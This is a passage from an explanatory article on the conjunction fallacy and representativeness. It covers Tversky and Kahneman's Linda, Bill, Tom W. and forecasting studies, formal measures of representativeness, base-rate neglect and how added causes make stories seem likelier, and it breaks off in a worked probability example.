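# Why detailed stories seem more probable: representativeness, narrative detail and errors in probability judgement

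## Probability, conjunctions and the Linda problem

The conjunction fallacy is the error of judging a combined statement, "A and B", to be more probable than one of its parts. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in the early 1980s. In their best-known example, most people think that Linda, a fictional woman, is more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. The error matters in forecasting, medicine and law, where people often have to weigh detailed accounts, and every detail is one more thing that has to be true. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge how well an outcome fits their picture of a person or situation, or how well a cause explains it, and then report that judgement as a probability. Other researchers dispute this explanation, and some deny that the usual answer is a mistake.

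### Events as sets of possibilities

In probability theory, an event is a set of possibilities. Throwing a 10 with two dice, for instance, is a set of three: a 4 and a 6, a 5 and a 5, and a 6 and a 4. A statement's extension is the set of possibilities in which it is true, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of those possibilities.

Suppose someone draws one card from a shuffled pack of 52. The probability that the card is red is 26/52, and the probability that it is a red queen is 2/52. Both red queens are among the 26 red cards, so adding "and a queen" to "red" removes 24 cards from the set and adds none.

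The general proof takes the same step. Any event B divides into two parts that cannot overlap, the cases where A is also true and the cases where it is not:

P(B) = P(A and B) + P(B and not A)

P(B) is the sum of P(A and B) and the probability of B without A. No probability is negative, so P(A and B) cannot be larger than P(B) or, by the same reasoning, P(A). This is the conjunction rule. P(A and B) equals P(B) only when the probability of B without A is zero. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) call the rule perhaps the most basic qualitative law of probability. They note that it also holds in several rivals to the standard theory, such as Shafer's belief functions and Zadeh's possibility theory, so doubting the standard theory is not enough reason to reject the rule.

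The conjunction rule holds whether or not the events are independent. Two events are independent if learning that one has happened leaves the probability of the other unchanged, and only then does multiplying their separate probabilities give the probability of both. Colour and rank are independent in a pack of cards. Half the pack is red and one card in thirteen is a queen, so the probability of a red queen is 1/2 × 1/13, or 1/26. Colour and suit are not independent. Every heart is red, so "red and a heart" has a probability of 1/4, whereas multiplying the separate probabilities would give 1/8. But 1/4 is also the probability of "a heart", so the conjunction is no more probable than that event alone. The formula for both cases is P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A given B). Because P(A given B) cannot exceed 1, the conjunction cannot be more probable than B. A close link between two events, such as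 a cause and its usual effect, can therefore raise the probability of the conjunction to that of the less probable event, but no higher.

The rule also applies to cases that cannot be repeated. A probability for a single case like Linda's expresses a degree of belief, but it still follows the arithmetic of sets. In Tversky and Kahneman's example, the probability that the man in the next aeroplane seat is unmarried equals the probability that he is a bachelor plus the probability that he is divorced or widowed.

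According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a well-known argument that people's degrees of belief should obey that arithmetic goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey and treats a degree of belief as the price at which a person would buy or sell a bet. Suppose a bettor puts a price of 30 cents on a ticket that pays a dollar if Linda is a bank teller, and 50 cents on a ticket that pays a dollar if she is a feminist bank teller. A bookmaker buys the first ticket from the bettor and sells the bettor the second, which leaves the bettor 20 cents down. If Linda is a feminist bank teller, the two payouts cancel, and if she is not a bank teller, neither ticket pays. If she is a bank teller but not a feminist, the bettor owes a further dollar, so the bettor loses money in every case.

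The argument has known weaknesses. A person can decline to bet, may never meet a clever bookmaker, and would make a certain gain if the same bets ran the other way. Ramsey and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti therefore treated the sure loss as a sign that the person's beliefs are inconsistent, rather than as a financial risk of holding them. The conjunction rule hardly needs this argument, because it can be shown without setting prices for bets. A ticket on "bank teller" pays whenever a ticket on "feminist bank teller" pays, and may also pay when the other does not, so "bank teller" is more probable.

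### Why psychologists test consistency

Psychologists who study vision can compare an object's measured size with the size people report, but those who study probability judgement usually have no correct value to compare with people's answers. People with different knowledge may reasonably assign different probabilities to the same event, and outside games of chance and random sampling, probability theory seldom gives a correct figure. It only restricts how a person's probabilities can relate to one another.

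One person may give Linda a 1% chance of being a bank teller and another may give her 30%, and neither is demonstrably wrong. Researchers therefore test probabilistic consistency, which is whether a set of judgements agrees with the laws of probability. A person who gives 5% for "bank teller" and 20% for "feminist bank teller" has made an error, regardless of Linda's actual job.

When two judgements are inconsistent, this method cannot show which one is wrong. The 5% may be too low, the 20% may be too high, or both may be off. Consistent judgements can also be inaccurate. A gambler who thinks that tails becomes more likely after each run of heads could hold a consistent set of probabilities and still be wrong about coins.

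### The Linda problem

The Linda problem opens with a short personality sketch. Linda is 31, single, "outspoken and very bright". She studied philosophy, cared deeply as a student about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. In the simplest version, the reader then has to choose which is more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and an active member of the feminist movement.

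Tversky and Kahneman put this version to 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia, and 85% chose the second statement. Reversing the order of the statements for half the students made no difference. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so on the ordinary reading of the two sentences, choosing the second breaks the conjunction rule. Researchers have long disputed whether the students read them that way. The effect depends on the sketch. When Tversky and Kahneman left it out and called Linda only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone ranked the conjunction as less probable than either of its parts.

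The two-option question came late in the research. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *Judgments Of and By Representativeness*, report that they first tested the idea in Jerusalem in 1974, with 184 participants and four personality sketches. A sketch might fit the stereotype of a cab driver but clash with that of a Labour party supporter, or the reverse. Some participants ranked a list of possibilities containing the ill-fitting description and four fillers. Others ranked the same list, but with a description that combined both stereotypes in place of the ill-fitting one. The combined description ranked higher. Linda and a dull accountant named Bill later replaced the original material, which made sense only in Israel.

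The Jerusalem study was an indirect test, in which one group judged the conjunction, another judged the part, and the experimenters compared the results. Tversky and Kahneman call a violation found this way a conjunction error. They reserve the term conjunction fallacy for a violation in a direct test, in which the same person judges both statements and ranks the conjunction higher. The distinction matters because no participant in an indirect test has contradicted himself. The experimenters infer the error by assuming that the two groups are alike, and a participant who sees only one statement has no occasion to apply the conjunction rule.

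The 1983 paper further divides direct tests into subtle and transparent ones. In the subtle form of the Linda problem, participants rank eight statements by probability. "Bank teller" is sixth and the conjunction is eighth, among fillers such as "Linda is a psychiatric social worker". Nothing points out that one statement includes the other. A transparent test makes that relation hard to miss. The two-option question does this by removing the fillers.

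Tversky and Kahneman expected the error to become less common as they moved through this series, and were surprised when it did not. In the subtle test, 89% of 88 undergraduates with no background in statistics ranked the conjunction above "bank teller". Ranked against the five fillers, the conjunction averaged 3.3 and "bank teller" 4.4 (a lower number means more probable). The indirect test gave the same averages, so seeing both statements had made no difference to these students. On the two-option question, 85% made the error, and the 1981 report gives a similar figure, 87% of 86 people.

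Direct tests show whether people use the conjunction rule when they have the chance, while indirect tests show their intuitions when nothing prompts them to use it. Tversky and Kahneman thought indirect tests were closer to ordinary life, where a physician or a judge usually considers one possibility without comparing it with a broader one. The researchers designed the problems to bring out the error, so the percentages don't estimate how often people make it from day to day.

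### Heuristics

The proposed explanation for these results is that people use a heuristic, meaning that they answer a hard question by relying on an easier assessment. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) introduced the idea in *Judgment under uncertainty* by comparing it to the way people judge distance by sight. The more sharply people see an object, the closer they think it is. This generally works, because in any one scene distant objects look more blurred than near ones. However, people overestimate distances in poor visibility and underestimate them on very clear days. These predictable errors show that people are using sharpness to judge distance.

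The 1974 article never defined the term. Kahneman (2018), the text of his 2002 Nobel lecture, acknowledges this and gives a definition he later developed with the psychologist Shane Frederick, under the name attribute substitution. A person sets out to judge one attribute but instead reports a related one that comes to mind more readily. For example, someone estimating what proportion of long-distance relationships end within a year may instead judge how easily examples of quick break-ups come to mind. Kahneman believes that such people understand the question but do not notice that they have answered a different one.

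Tversky and Kahneman's 1983 account is looser and starts from "natural assessments", the judgements of similarity, cause and ease of recall that people make all the time without being asked. People may deliberately use such an assessment to estimate a probability. The assessment may also act as an anchor, pulling the estimate towards itself even when they don't intend to use it, or they may fail to distinguish the assessment from the probability. A high rate of conjunction errors does not by itself show which of these mental processes produced them.

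### Fit to a type, and the quality of a story

In one version of the explanation, people judge probability by how well something fits a type. Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article describes Steve, who is shy, helpful, tidy and fond of detail, and asks how people would judge whether he is a farmer, salesman, airline pilot, librarian or physician. Tversky and Kahneman report that in problems like this, people rank the occupations by probability in the same order as by similarity to the stereotype, even though farmers far outnumber librarians. They call this kind of fit representativeness, a term that covers more than resemblance. On this account, "feminist bank teller" seems more probable than "bank teller" because it fits Linda better.

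In the second version, people judge probability by the quality of a story. Kahneman and Tversky (1981), in *The Simulation Heuristic*, suggest that people often answer a question about the future by running a mental model of the situation and noting how easily it reaches the outcome. They describe a good scenario as one that gets from the starting point to the outcome through unsurprising intermediate events. Its plausibility seems to depend much more on its least plausible step than on the number of steps, but each uncertain step lowers the probability of the whole story. If a story has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of following from those before it, the whole story has a chance of about 35%, although no single step looks doubtful. Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that they had little evidence at this stage, only informal observations and some hypotheses they thought promising.

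Their other report of that year connects the idea to the conjunction rule. Extra detail can only lower the probability of a scenario, but it may make the scenario seem more likely by making it more coherent. Tversky and Kahneman conclude that "a good story is often less probable than a less satisfactory one." They give the example of a defendant who "left the scene of the crime". The claim may seem more plausible if we add that he left because he feared being accused of murder, even though he might have left for many other reasons.

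The two versions overlap, since a story can seem good because the people in it behave as expected for their type, and Tversky and Kahneman count the relation between a cause and its effect as a form of representativeness. The distinction is still useful because the Linda problem is mainly evidence for the first version, as nothing in the problem suggests that feminism causes anyone to work in a bank.

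The second idea has no settled name. Kahneman and Tversky wrote of the "goodness" of scenarios. Dawes (1999), in *A message from psychologists to economists*, made the broader claim that people handle probabilistic information badly unless it comes with a "good story". On the web forum LessWrong the phrase is *burdensome details*, and one reader's comment there uses "plausibility effect". "Narrative bias" usually means something else. Betsch, Haase and colleagues (2015), in *The narrative bias revisited*, use it for the influence of a story about a single case on people who also have the relevant statistics. "Narrative-detail heuristic" means treating the fitting details of a story as a sign that the story is probable. It, too, is a descriptive label and not an established technical term.

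## What representativeness is and how it differs from probability

Representativeness, unlike the narrative-detail heuristic, is an established technical term, although its meaning has widened over time. *Subjective probability* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1982, a reprint of their 1972 paper) describes a person who judges the probability of an event or sample by how similar it is to its parent population in essential properties, and by how well it reflects the salient features of the process that produced it. Coin tosses show why the definition has two parts. Three heads followed by three tails has the expected proportion of heads, but the order looks too neat for chance. Every exact sequence of six tosses of a fair coin has the same probability, 1 in 64, but Tversky and Kahneman (1973) report that the sequence people judge most probable matches both the expected proportion of heads and the irregularity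 of a random process.

Tversky and Kahneman's 1983 paper on the conjunction fallacy defines representativeness more broadly, as the degree of correspondence between an outcome and a model. The model may be a person, a coin or the world economy, and the corresponding outcome a marital status, a run of heads and tails or the price of gold. The outcome's salient features may match the model's, which is similarity, or the model may have a propensity to produce the outcome. In their example, suicide does not resemble anybody, but people find it representative of a person they believe is disposed to it. Representativeness therefore also depends on beliefs about causes and correlations, so the concept covers stories as well as stereotypes.

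Representativeness runs in one direction. A robin can be representative of birds, and a sample can be representative of its population, but it sounds odd to say the reverse. We can, however, ask both how probable a sample is, given the population, and how probable it is that a particular population was the source of the sample. *Representativeness and fallacies of probability judgment*, a review of the evidence, notes that researchers have used the heuristic to explain both judgements, although the probability of a source also depends on other things, such as how probable that source was beforehand. The Linda problem is of the second kind, since readers have the sketch and must judge which group of women it came from.

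### Where fit and frequency come apart

What fits a category well is usually also common in it, so judging probability by fit often works. A representative summer day is warm and sunny, and in many places most summer days are. Tversky and Kahneman looked for cases where fit and frequency differ, and asked separate groups of Stanford undergraduates about fit and about frequency.

In one case, 68% of 105 students said that weighing between 124 and 125 pounds was more representative of a female Stanford student than weighing more than 135 pounds. In a different group of 102, 78% said that more of these women weighed over 135 pounds than between 124 and 125. Both majorities can be right, because a highly specific outcome can be typical and still rare. The narrow interval is near the peak of the distribution, so a woman in it is a good example of the group, but few women fall into it because it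 is only a pound wide.

In another case, about Hollywood actresses, 65% of the 105 students said that being divorced more than four times was more representative of an actress than voting Democratic, while 83% of the 102 said that more actresses vote Democratic. According to the stereotype, repeated divorce is much more common among actresses than among other women. Such an attribute is diagnostic, meaning that it helps to tell members of the group from other people, and it can seem representative even if few members have it.

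Tversky and Kahneman also observe, without survey figures, that a chicken is a worse example of a bird than of an animal, and that rice is an unrepresentative vegetable but a representative food. Frequency cannot explain this, since every bird is an animal and chickens therefore make up at least as large a share of birds as of animals. Probability has to respect the inclusion of one class in another, but representativeness does not. Tversky and Kahneman therefore chose the conjunction rule as their test, because the two should differ most clearly there.

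In the surveys, most students who were asked how many actresses vote Democratic gave a sensible answer instead of reporting the stereotype. People can tell fit from frequency in some tasks, so the theory can claim only that they fail to do so in others.

### Ranking Bill and Linda by fit and by probability

Tversky and Kahneman tested whether the Linda problem is one of those tasks by having people rank the same statements by fit and by probability. They used descriptions of Linda and of Bill, who is 34, intelligent but unimaginative, "compulsive, and generally lifeless", strong in mathematics and weak in the humanities. The eight statements about Bill included "Bill is an accountant", "Bill plays jazz for a hobby" and one combining the two.

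A group of 88 undergraduates ranked the statements by how closely Bill or Linda resembled the typical member of each class. For Bill, 87% put the accountant above the jazz-playing accountant, and the jazz-playing accountant above the jazz player. For Linda, 85% put the feminist above the feminist bank teller, and the feminist bank teller above the bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman see nothing wrong with these answers. Similarity depends on both shared and distinguishing features, so adding a shared feature makes two things more alike. If one drawn face has eyebrows, adding eyebrows to another makes the two more similar. Adding "active in the feminist movement" to "bank teller" likewise makes the description more similar to Linda, but it also reduces the number of women who fit it.

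Other participants ranked the statements by probability. Their average ranks correlated with the average ranks for resemblance at .96 for Bill and .98 for Linda, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation. In the same series of studies, the correlations for physicians who ranked symptoms were above .95.

Because different people did the two rankings, nobody was trying to keep one set of answers in line with the other. The correlations show that people ranked the statements by probability in almost exactly the same order as others ranked them by resemblance. They are weaker evidence about the pair that tests the conjunction rule. Two rankings of eight items that differ only in the order of two neighbouring items still have a rank correlation of .976. A group could therefore follow resemblance everywhere except on the critical pair, obey the conjunction rule there, and produce much the same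 correlation. The error rate on that pair is better evidence. Across the direct tests, 88% of answers broke the rule, about the same as the share of people who ranked the conjunction higher for resemblance.

Neither figure shows why people answered as they did. They may have based their probabilities on resemblance, or a different judgement, such as how strongly the sketch supports each statement, may have produced both rankings. Some participants may have taken "probable" to mean something close to "fitting", in which case the two groups were answering nearly the same question. Averages can also agree closely even when many individual answers differ from them. Removing Linda's sketch makes the error almost disappear, so the sketch is a cause of the error, but that comparison does not show which judgement about the sketch produces it.

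### How a judgement of fit becomes a probability

In *Representativeness Revisited*, Kahneman and Frederick (2002) present attribute substitution as an extension of earlier accounts of heuristics. In the Linda problem, people are asked how probable it is that Linda belongs to a group, but they report how much she resembles its typical member.

The explanation works only if people notice resemblance without being asked to. Tversky and Kahneman illustrate this with the remark that Woody Allen's aunt had hoped he would become a dentist. Listeners immediately compare Allen with their idea of a dentist, and the mismatch presumably makes the remark mildly funny.

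People can make such errors even when they know the rule. Kahneman and Frederick describe a 1969 survey of 84 people at two psychology meetings, including several who had written statistics textbooks. The respondents put too much confidence in the results of small samples, although most could have found the correct answers with a quick calculation. Kahneman and Frederick infer that these experts had two ways of answering, one fast and effortless, the other slow and governed by rules.

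A deliberate strategy is the easiest to recognise of the processes that the 1983 paper allows for. A reader using one would reason that the statement mentioning feminism is more probable because Linda is more like a feminist than a bank teller, and could give that reason if asked. Tversky and Kahneman found some support for this when they showed 58 students two arguments. One was that "bank teller" is more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The other was that "feminist bank teller" is more likely because Linda resembles an active feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. Most of the students (65%) found the resemblance argument more convincing. This shows that many people accept resemblance as a good reason once they see it in writing, but they may not have used it when they first answered.

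Resemblance might also work as an anchor. Tversky and Kahneman compare this effect to a picture that shows depth and contains two objects drawn the same size. The object that seems further away looks larger, even as a shape on the paper. Viewers do not confuse the size of the object with the size of its image, but their impression of one affects their judgement of the other.

Finally, the reader might confuse the two questions, which is the process closest to attribute substitution. These differences matter in practice because clearer wording ought to help a reader who has confused the questions, while a reader using a deliberate strategy would need an argument against it. An anchored reader might still feel drawn towards the anchor after accepting that argument.

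### Linda among 100,000 women

Linda's sketch can favour "feminist bank teller" even though "bank teller" remains more probable, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose a city has 100,000 women, of whom 2,000 are bank tellers, and 200 of those bank tellers are feminists. The sketch fits 1,000 of the women, including 20 of the feminist bank tellers and 2 of the other bank tellers.

| | Bank tellers | Feminist bank tellers |
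|---|---|---|
| Women in the group | 2,000 | 200 |
| Women in the group who fit the sketch | 22 | 20 |
| Share of the group who fit the sketch | 22/2,000 = .011 | 20/200 = .10 |
| Share of the 1,000 fitting women who are in the group | 22/1,000 = .022 | 20/1,000 = .020 |

The third row gives the likelihood of the sketch, which is the probability that a woman in the group fits it. The sketch is about nine times as likely for a feminist bank teller as for a bank teller. The last row gives the probability that a woman who fits the sketch belongs to the group, which is the probability to be judged in the Linda problem. "Bank teller" is slightly more probable here, and it could not be less probable whatever numbers were chosen, because the 20 feminist bank tellers are among the 22 bank tellers.

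The two rows differ because the groups differ in size. A feminist bank teller is about nine times as likely to fit the description as a bank teller in general, but there are ten times as many bank tellers, so slightly more bank tellers fit it in total.

Before anyone reads the sketch, a woman picked at random has a probability of .020 of being a bank teller and .002 of being a feminist bank teller. Given the sketch, the probabilities are .022 and .020. The sketch multiplies the probability of "feminist bank teller" by ten but barely changes that of "bank teller". A reader who feels that the sketch strongly supports the conjunction is right, but would be wrong to report the size of that increase as the final probability.

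### Formal definitions

Several researchers have tried to replace the informal notion of fit with a quantity from probability theory. One candidate is the likelihood, shown in the third row of the table. Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001), in *The Rational Basis of Representativeness*, attribute this proposal to the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage and agree that it gives the usual answer to the Linda problem. They reject it as a general definition because outcomes with the same likelihood can differ in representativeness. A fair coin is as likely to produce five heads in a row as any particular mixed sequence of five, but the mixed sequence seems more representative.

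Tenenbaum and Griffiths propose to compare the likelihood under one hypothesis with the likelihood under its alternatives. If d is the evidence and h the hypothesis, then

representativeness of d for h = log [ P(d given h) / P(d given not-h) ]

A positive value means that the evidence favours the hypothesis, a negative value means that the evidence counts against it, and zero means that the evidence makes no difference. Statisticians and philosophers already use this quantity to measure how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, independently of how probable the hypothesis was beforehand.

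In the city of 100,000 women, the sketch fits 10% of feminist bank tellers and about 0.98% of the other women (980 of 99,800). The ratio of these percentages is 10.2, and its natural logarithm is 2.3. The sketch fits 1.1% of all bank tellers and just under 1% of the other women (978 of 98,000), which gives a ratio of 1.1 and a logarithm of 0.1. By this measure, Linda's sketch is highly representative of feminist bank tellers but only slightly representative of bank tellers in general.

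To get a probability from the ratio, we use Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, and multiply the ratio by the prior odds. For "feminist bank teller" the prior odds were 200 to 99,800, and multiplying by 10.2 gives 20 to 980. For "bank teller" they were 2,000 to 98,000, and multiplying by 1.1 gives 22 to 978. The conjunction is therefore less probable, even though someone who compared only the ratios would rank it first.

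The same measure accounts for the actresses. Voting Democratic is common among both actresses and other women, so the ratio is close to 1. Repeated divorce is rare in both groups but, if the stereotype is right, much rarer outside Hollywood. Tenenbaum and Griffiths work through a coin example with three possibilities: a fair coin, with a prior probability of 90%; a two-headed coin, with 5%; and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, also with 5%. Five heads in a row have a probability of about .03 for the fair coin and an average of about .54 for the two alternatives, which gives a score of −2.85. A particular sequence of three heads and two tails is just as probable for the fair coin but averages only about .017 for the alternatives, which gives a score of 0.59.

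People judge how well a set of examples represents a category partly by the set's variety, not only by how typical each member is. Tenenbaum and Griffiths showed 138 students drawings of 30 "widgets" that varied in size around an average, and then samples of three. The students rated how well each sample represented the factory's output, on a scale from 1 to 10. Three widgets of almost exactly average size scored 5.2, although that was the most likely size and the sample therefore had the highest likelihood. A sample with about the same spread as the full set scored 7.1. Another 135 students rated a robin, an eagle and a seagull as more representative of birds than three robins, by 6.3 to 5.1, even though people judged the robin the best example on its own. Likelihood doesn't account for variety in this way because it only multiplies the scores of the individual members. The ratio measure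 penalises samples that are too narrow as well as samples that are too broad.

When 278 students rated how representative various coin sequences were of four processes, their ratings correlated at .94 with the ratio measure, .92 with a measure based on similarity, and .87 with likelihood. All three correlations are high, which is another reason not to infer a particular mental process from the correlations for Bill and Linda. A second data set, on how strongly facts about three mammals support a conclusion about all mammals, separated the measures better. Likelihood had a weak negative correlation with people's judgements. The ratio measure correlated at .80 and the best similarity measure at .88, but the difference between these two was not significant. Tenenbaum and Griffiths suggest that similarity may describe how people make the judgement, while the ratio explains why judging that way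 usually works well.

Their experiments concern what people mean by a good example. Participants did not judge the probability of a conjunction, so the results support the ratio as a definition of fit but do not show that fit causes the conjunction fallacy. The definition also needs a list of alternatives. The score for five heads in a row would change if the list left out a two-headed coin, and in everyday cases the researcher has to guess which alternatives people have in mind.

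### Base rates

The prior odds in Bayes' rule are base rates, and a person who judges by fit alone leaves them out. Kahneman and Tversky (1973) tested this in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, a decade before the main Linda study, with a sketch of a graduate student called Tom W. Tom is intelligent, orderly and rather dull, likes corny puns and science fiction, and shows little sympathy for other people. One group ranked nine fields of study by how similar Tom was to a typical student in each. A second group estimated what percentage of all graduate students were in each field. A third group, made up of 114 psychology graduate students, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying each one.

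The likelihood ranking correlated .97 with similarity and −.65 with the estimated size of the fields. More than 95% of the psychology students thought Tom was more likely to be in computer science than in humanities or education, although the estimated size of humanities and education was about three times that of computer science. A sufficiently reliable sketch could justify that judgement. But the students knew that the sketch came from projective tests, in which a psychologist interprets a person's responses to ambiguous material. Their median estimate was that predictions from such tests would pick the right field only 23% of the time. Given how unreliable they thought the tests were, they should have stayed closer to the base rates.

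In a further experiment, Kahneman and Tversky gave participants short descriptions and told them that the people described came from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, or of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. When asked about a man they knew nothing about, the two groups correctly put the probability that he was an engineer at 30% and 70%. When they had descriptions, their average answers were 50% and 55%. Under Bayes' rule, a description that justified 50% in the first pool would justify about 84% in the second. One description, of a man called Dick, contained no clues to his profession, yet the median answer for him was 50% in both groups. An uninformative description was enough to make people set aside base rates that they used correctly without one.

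The base rates did have a small, statistically significant effect, so "neglect" means giving them far too little weight. Base-rate neglect is a different error from the conjunction fallacy. To show that someone has neglected a base rate, a researcher needs to know or assume how good the other evidence is, or vary the base rate and see whether answers change enough. Ranking a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts is inconsistent whatever the base rates are.

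Most later work has concentrated on the study of engineers and lawyers. Chan and Feldman (2024), in *Representativeness heuristic in intuitive predictions*, set out a plan to repeat all seven of the 1973 studies with American participants. The document was written before data collection and uses simulated numbers in place of results, so it is not yet evidence for or against the original findings.

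### The difference from availability

Violations of inclusion can come from availability as well as representativeness. Availability is the heuristic of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman gave students 60 seconds to list seven-letter words. Those looking for words that end in "-ing" produced 6.4 on average, and those looking for words with "n" as the sixth letter produced 2.9. Every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has "n" as its sixth letter, so the second group could have listed every word the first group did.

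The estimates followed the same pattern. One group estimated how many of the "-ing" words would appear in four pages of a novel, about 2,000 words, and another group did the same for the words with "n" in sixth place. The median estimates were 13.4 and 4.7. For a similar pair, words ending in "-ly" and words with "l" as the second-last letter, the medians were 8.8 and 4.4.

The narrower description gives memory a better cue. Resemblance has no obvious part in this, because there is no sketch or stereotype for a word to match. In the Linda problem, by contrast, the longer statement matches the sketch better, and few readers are likely to recall more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers. Stories can involve both heuristics, because a detail can make an event easier to imagine as well as more fitting. A conjunction error about a story is therefore not enough to show that representativeness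 produced it.

### Is the concept too vague to test?

Kahneman and Tversky argued that representativeness doesn't need to be defined in advance, because researchers can measure it by asking people what is representative of what. According to Tenenbaum and Griffiths, critics including Gigerenzer replied that the concept is too vague to explain people's judgements of probability. If "more representative" only means "people judged it more probable", the explanation is circular.

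Measuring representativeness separately removes the simplest circularity. In the studies of Tom W., Bill and Linda, one group judged similarity and another judged probability, so the results could have contradicted the theory. They would have done so if the psychology students had ranked Tom's possible fields by size, or if people had ranked Linda's statements differently by resemblance and by probability.

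Ratings show that something fits but do not explain why. Tenenbaum and Griffiths point out that a similarity theorist can account for the actresses by giving marital status more weight than voting, but then has to explain the weight, and may be able to say only that repeated divorce seems typical of actresses. Ratings also do not predict when people will rely on fit. The students who judged how many actresses vote Democratic did not rely on the stereotype, and the participants who knew nothing about a man used the base rate. A theory that covers these results needs to specify which questions and kinds of information lead people to answer by fit.

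The wording of the definition is also still unsettled. Chan and Feldman rewrote the opening of their plan after a reviewer objected that readers might confuse representativeness with availability. The new version, in *Reply to PCIRR decision letter reviews #609*, defines representativeness as the resemblance of essential features, such as fit with a stereotype, and leaves out how strongly a model tends to produce an outcome. That definition is adequate for Tom W. and Linda, but for a story in which one event causes another, a rating of resemblance would measure the wrong thing. A researcher would have to ask how strongly people think the situation tends to produce the outcome.

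## How an added cause or motive makes an event seem likelier

In the Linda problem, being a feminist fits Linda's description but does not explain why she would work in a bank. Tversky and Kahneman also wrote problems in which the added detail helps explain the outcome and need not fit anyone's description. They expected a strong link between a cause and its effect to raise people's estimates of the probability that both occur.

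### Age and heart attacks

The simplest of these problems has no personality sketch. It asks about Mr F., one of the men in a health survey of a representative sample of adult men in British Columbia. Students were asked whether it is more probable that he has had one or more heart attacks, or that he has had one or more heart attacks and is over 55. Of 115 students, 58% chose the second answer. Being over 55 helps to explain a heart attack, but the detail did not appeal to the students by fitting Mr F., since they knew nothing about him that would make him seem old.

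Tversky and Kahneman tested whether this connection was responsible by removing it. In a new version, the longer statement was that Mr F. has had one or more heart attacks and that Mr G., an unrelated man in the same survey, is over 55. Mr G. is as likely to be over 55 as Mr F., but his age has no bearing on whether Mr F. has had a heart attack. The error rate fell to 29% of 90 respondents. The connection therefore seems to account for about half of the errors, and the rest need another explanation.

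People make the same error when they estimate percentages. In a group of 147 students, 65% gave a higher estimate for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men of any age who had had one.

A problem about Peter, a college runner whose best mile this season is 4:06, produced a more extreme result. The possible outcomes for his next race included a second half-mile under 1:55, a whole mile under 4 minutes, and both together. Of 96 Stanford students, 76% ranked the combination as likelier than at least one of its parts, and 48% ranked it as likelier than both. A fast second half would explain a fast mile, since a first half of 2:05 and a second of 1:55 add up to exactly four minutes. None of the students ranked a mile under 4 minutes as likelier than a mile under 4:06, so they could apply the logic of inclusion elsewhere in the list. The 48% figure also counts against the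 idea that people average the two probabilities, because an average cannot be higher than both.

### A motive for murder

Adding a motive can also make an event seem likelier. Tversky and Kahneman described John P., a meek, married man of 42 who runs an import-export company and has a conviction for smuggling precious stones and metals, including uranium. The police are investigating him again. The researchers asked 171 students to rank four possible findings by probability: that he is a child molester, a spy, a drug addict, or the killer of one of his employees. For half of the students, the last statement added that he killed the employee "to prevent him from talking to the police".

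Students gave the killing an average rank of 3.17 without the motive and 2.90 with it, where a lower number means more probable. The difference is small, but it is clearer when the killing is compared with one of the unchanged statements. The plain killing was judged more likely than drug addiction by 23% of students, and the killing with a motive by 50%. The version with the motive covers fewer possibilities, because Mr P. might have killed his employee for another reason, such as self-defence or revenge. No student saw both versions, so this was an indirect test.

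Tversky and Kahneman concluded from several problems like this one that adding a motive tends to raise the judged probability of an act when the motive is a reasonable explanation of the act, seems fairly likely in itself, and is not obvious. An obvious motive comes to mind as soon as the act is mentioned, so readers of the shorter statement have already taken it into account, and stating it adds little. They give no figures for the other problems, so these conditions summarize their experience and do not come from an experiment that varied each one separately.

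A detail can also make an accusation seem likelier without explaining the alleged crime. When the accused was a policeman with a reputation for violence, people thought it more likely that he both was in the heroin trade and had recently assaulted a suspect than that he was in the heroin trade. The assault does not cause drug dealing, but people expect it of a violent man, so this case resembles the Linda problem.

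### Floods, Poland and the price of oil

Forecasts often name a cause for the event they predict. In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students to estimate the probability of various events in 1983, on a nine-point scale from "less than .01%" to "50% or more". One group judged the probability of a massive flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. Another group judged the probability of an earthquake in California causing a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people. The geometric mean, an average that is less affected by a few very high answers, was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood. Other problems in the series showed the same pattern.

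The researchers repeated the study with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and gave an average of 0.14%. The other group estimated the probability that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high.

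Adding a cause had a smaller effect in a problem about oil. The forecasters put the probability of a 30% drop in American oil consumption at 0.22%, and of such a drop together with a dramatic rise in prices at 0.36%. Tversky and Kahneman speculate that a large drop in consumption already makes people think of high prices, so mentioning them adds less than mentioning Poland does. This fits the condition that a motive must not be obvious.

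The professionals made the error despite their experience, but the study has limits. All of these tests were indirect, and the gap in the Polish problem is smaller than the step between .1% and .5%, which were neighbouring options on the response scale. People who read only about broken relations may also not have thought of a crisis in Poland, in which case .14% was too low and the scenario reminded the other group of a real possibility. Listing ways an event could happen can raise its judged probability even if the list doesn't narrow the event. But anyone who raises the estimate for the scenario should raise the estimate for broken relations to at least the same level.

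### The probability of the effect given the cause

According to Tversky and Kahneman, people find it more natural to judge the probability of an effect given its cause than the probability that both will occur. The conditional probability, P(effect given cause), can be much higher than the probability of either event. They propose that people anchor on it, which raises their estimate of the probability that both events will occur.

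Some invented figures for the Polish scenario show how strong the pull could be. Suppose an invasion has a probability of 2%. If it happens, relations break down with a probability of 40%, and otherwise with a probability of 0.1%. Then

P(invasion and breakdown) = 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.8%

P(breakdown) = 0.8% + (0.98 × 0.1%) = about 0.9%

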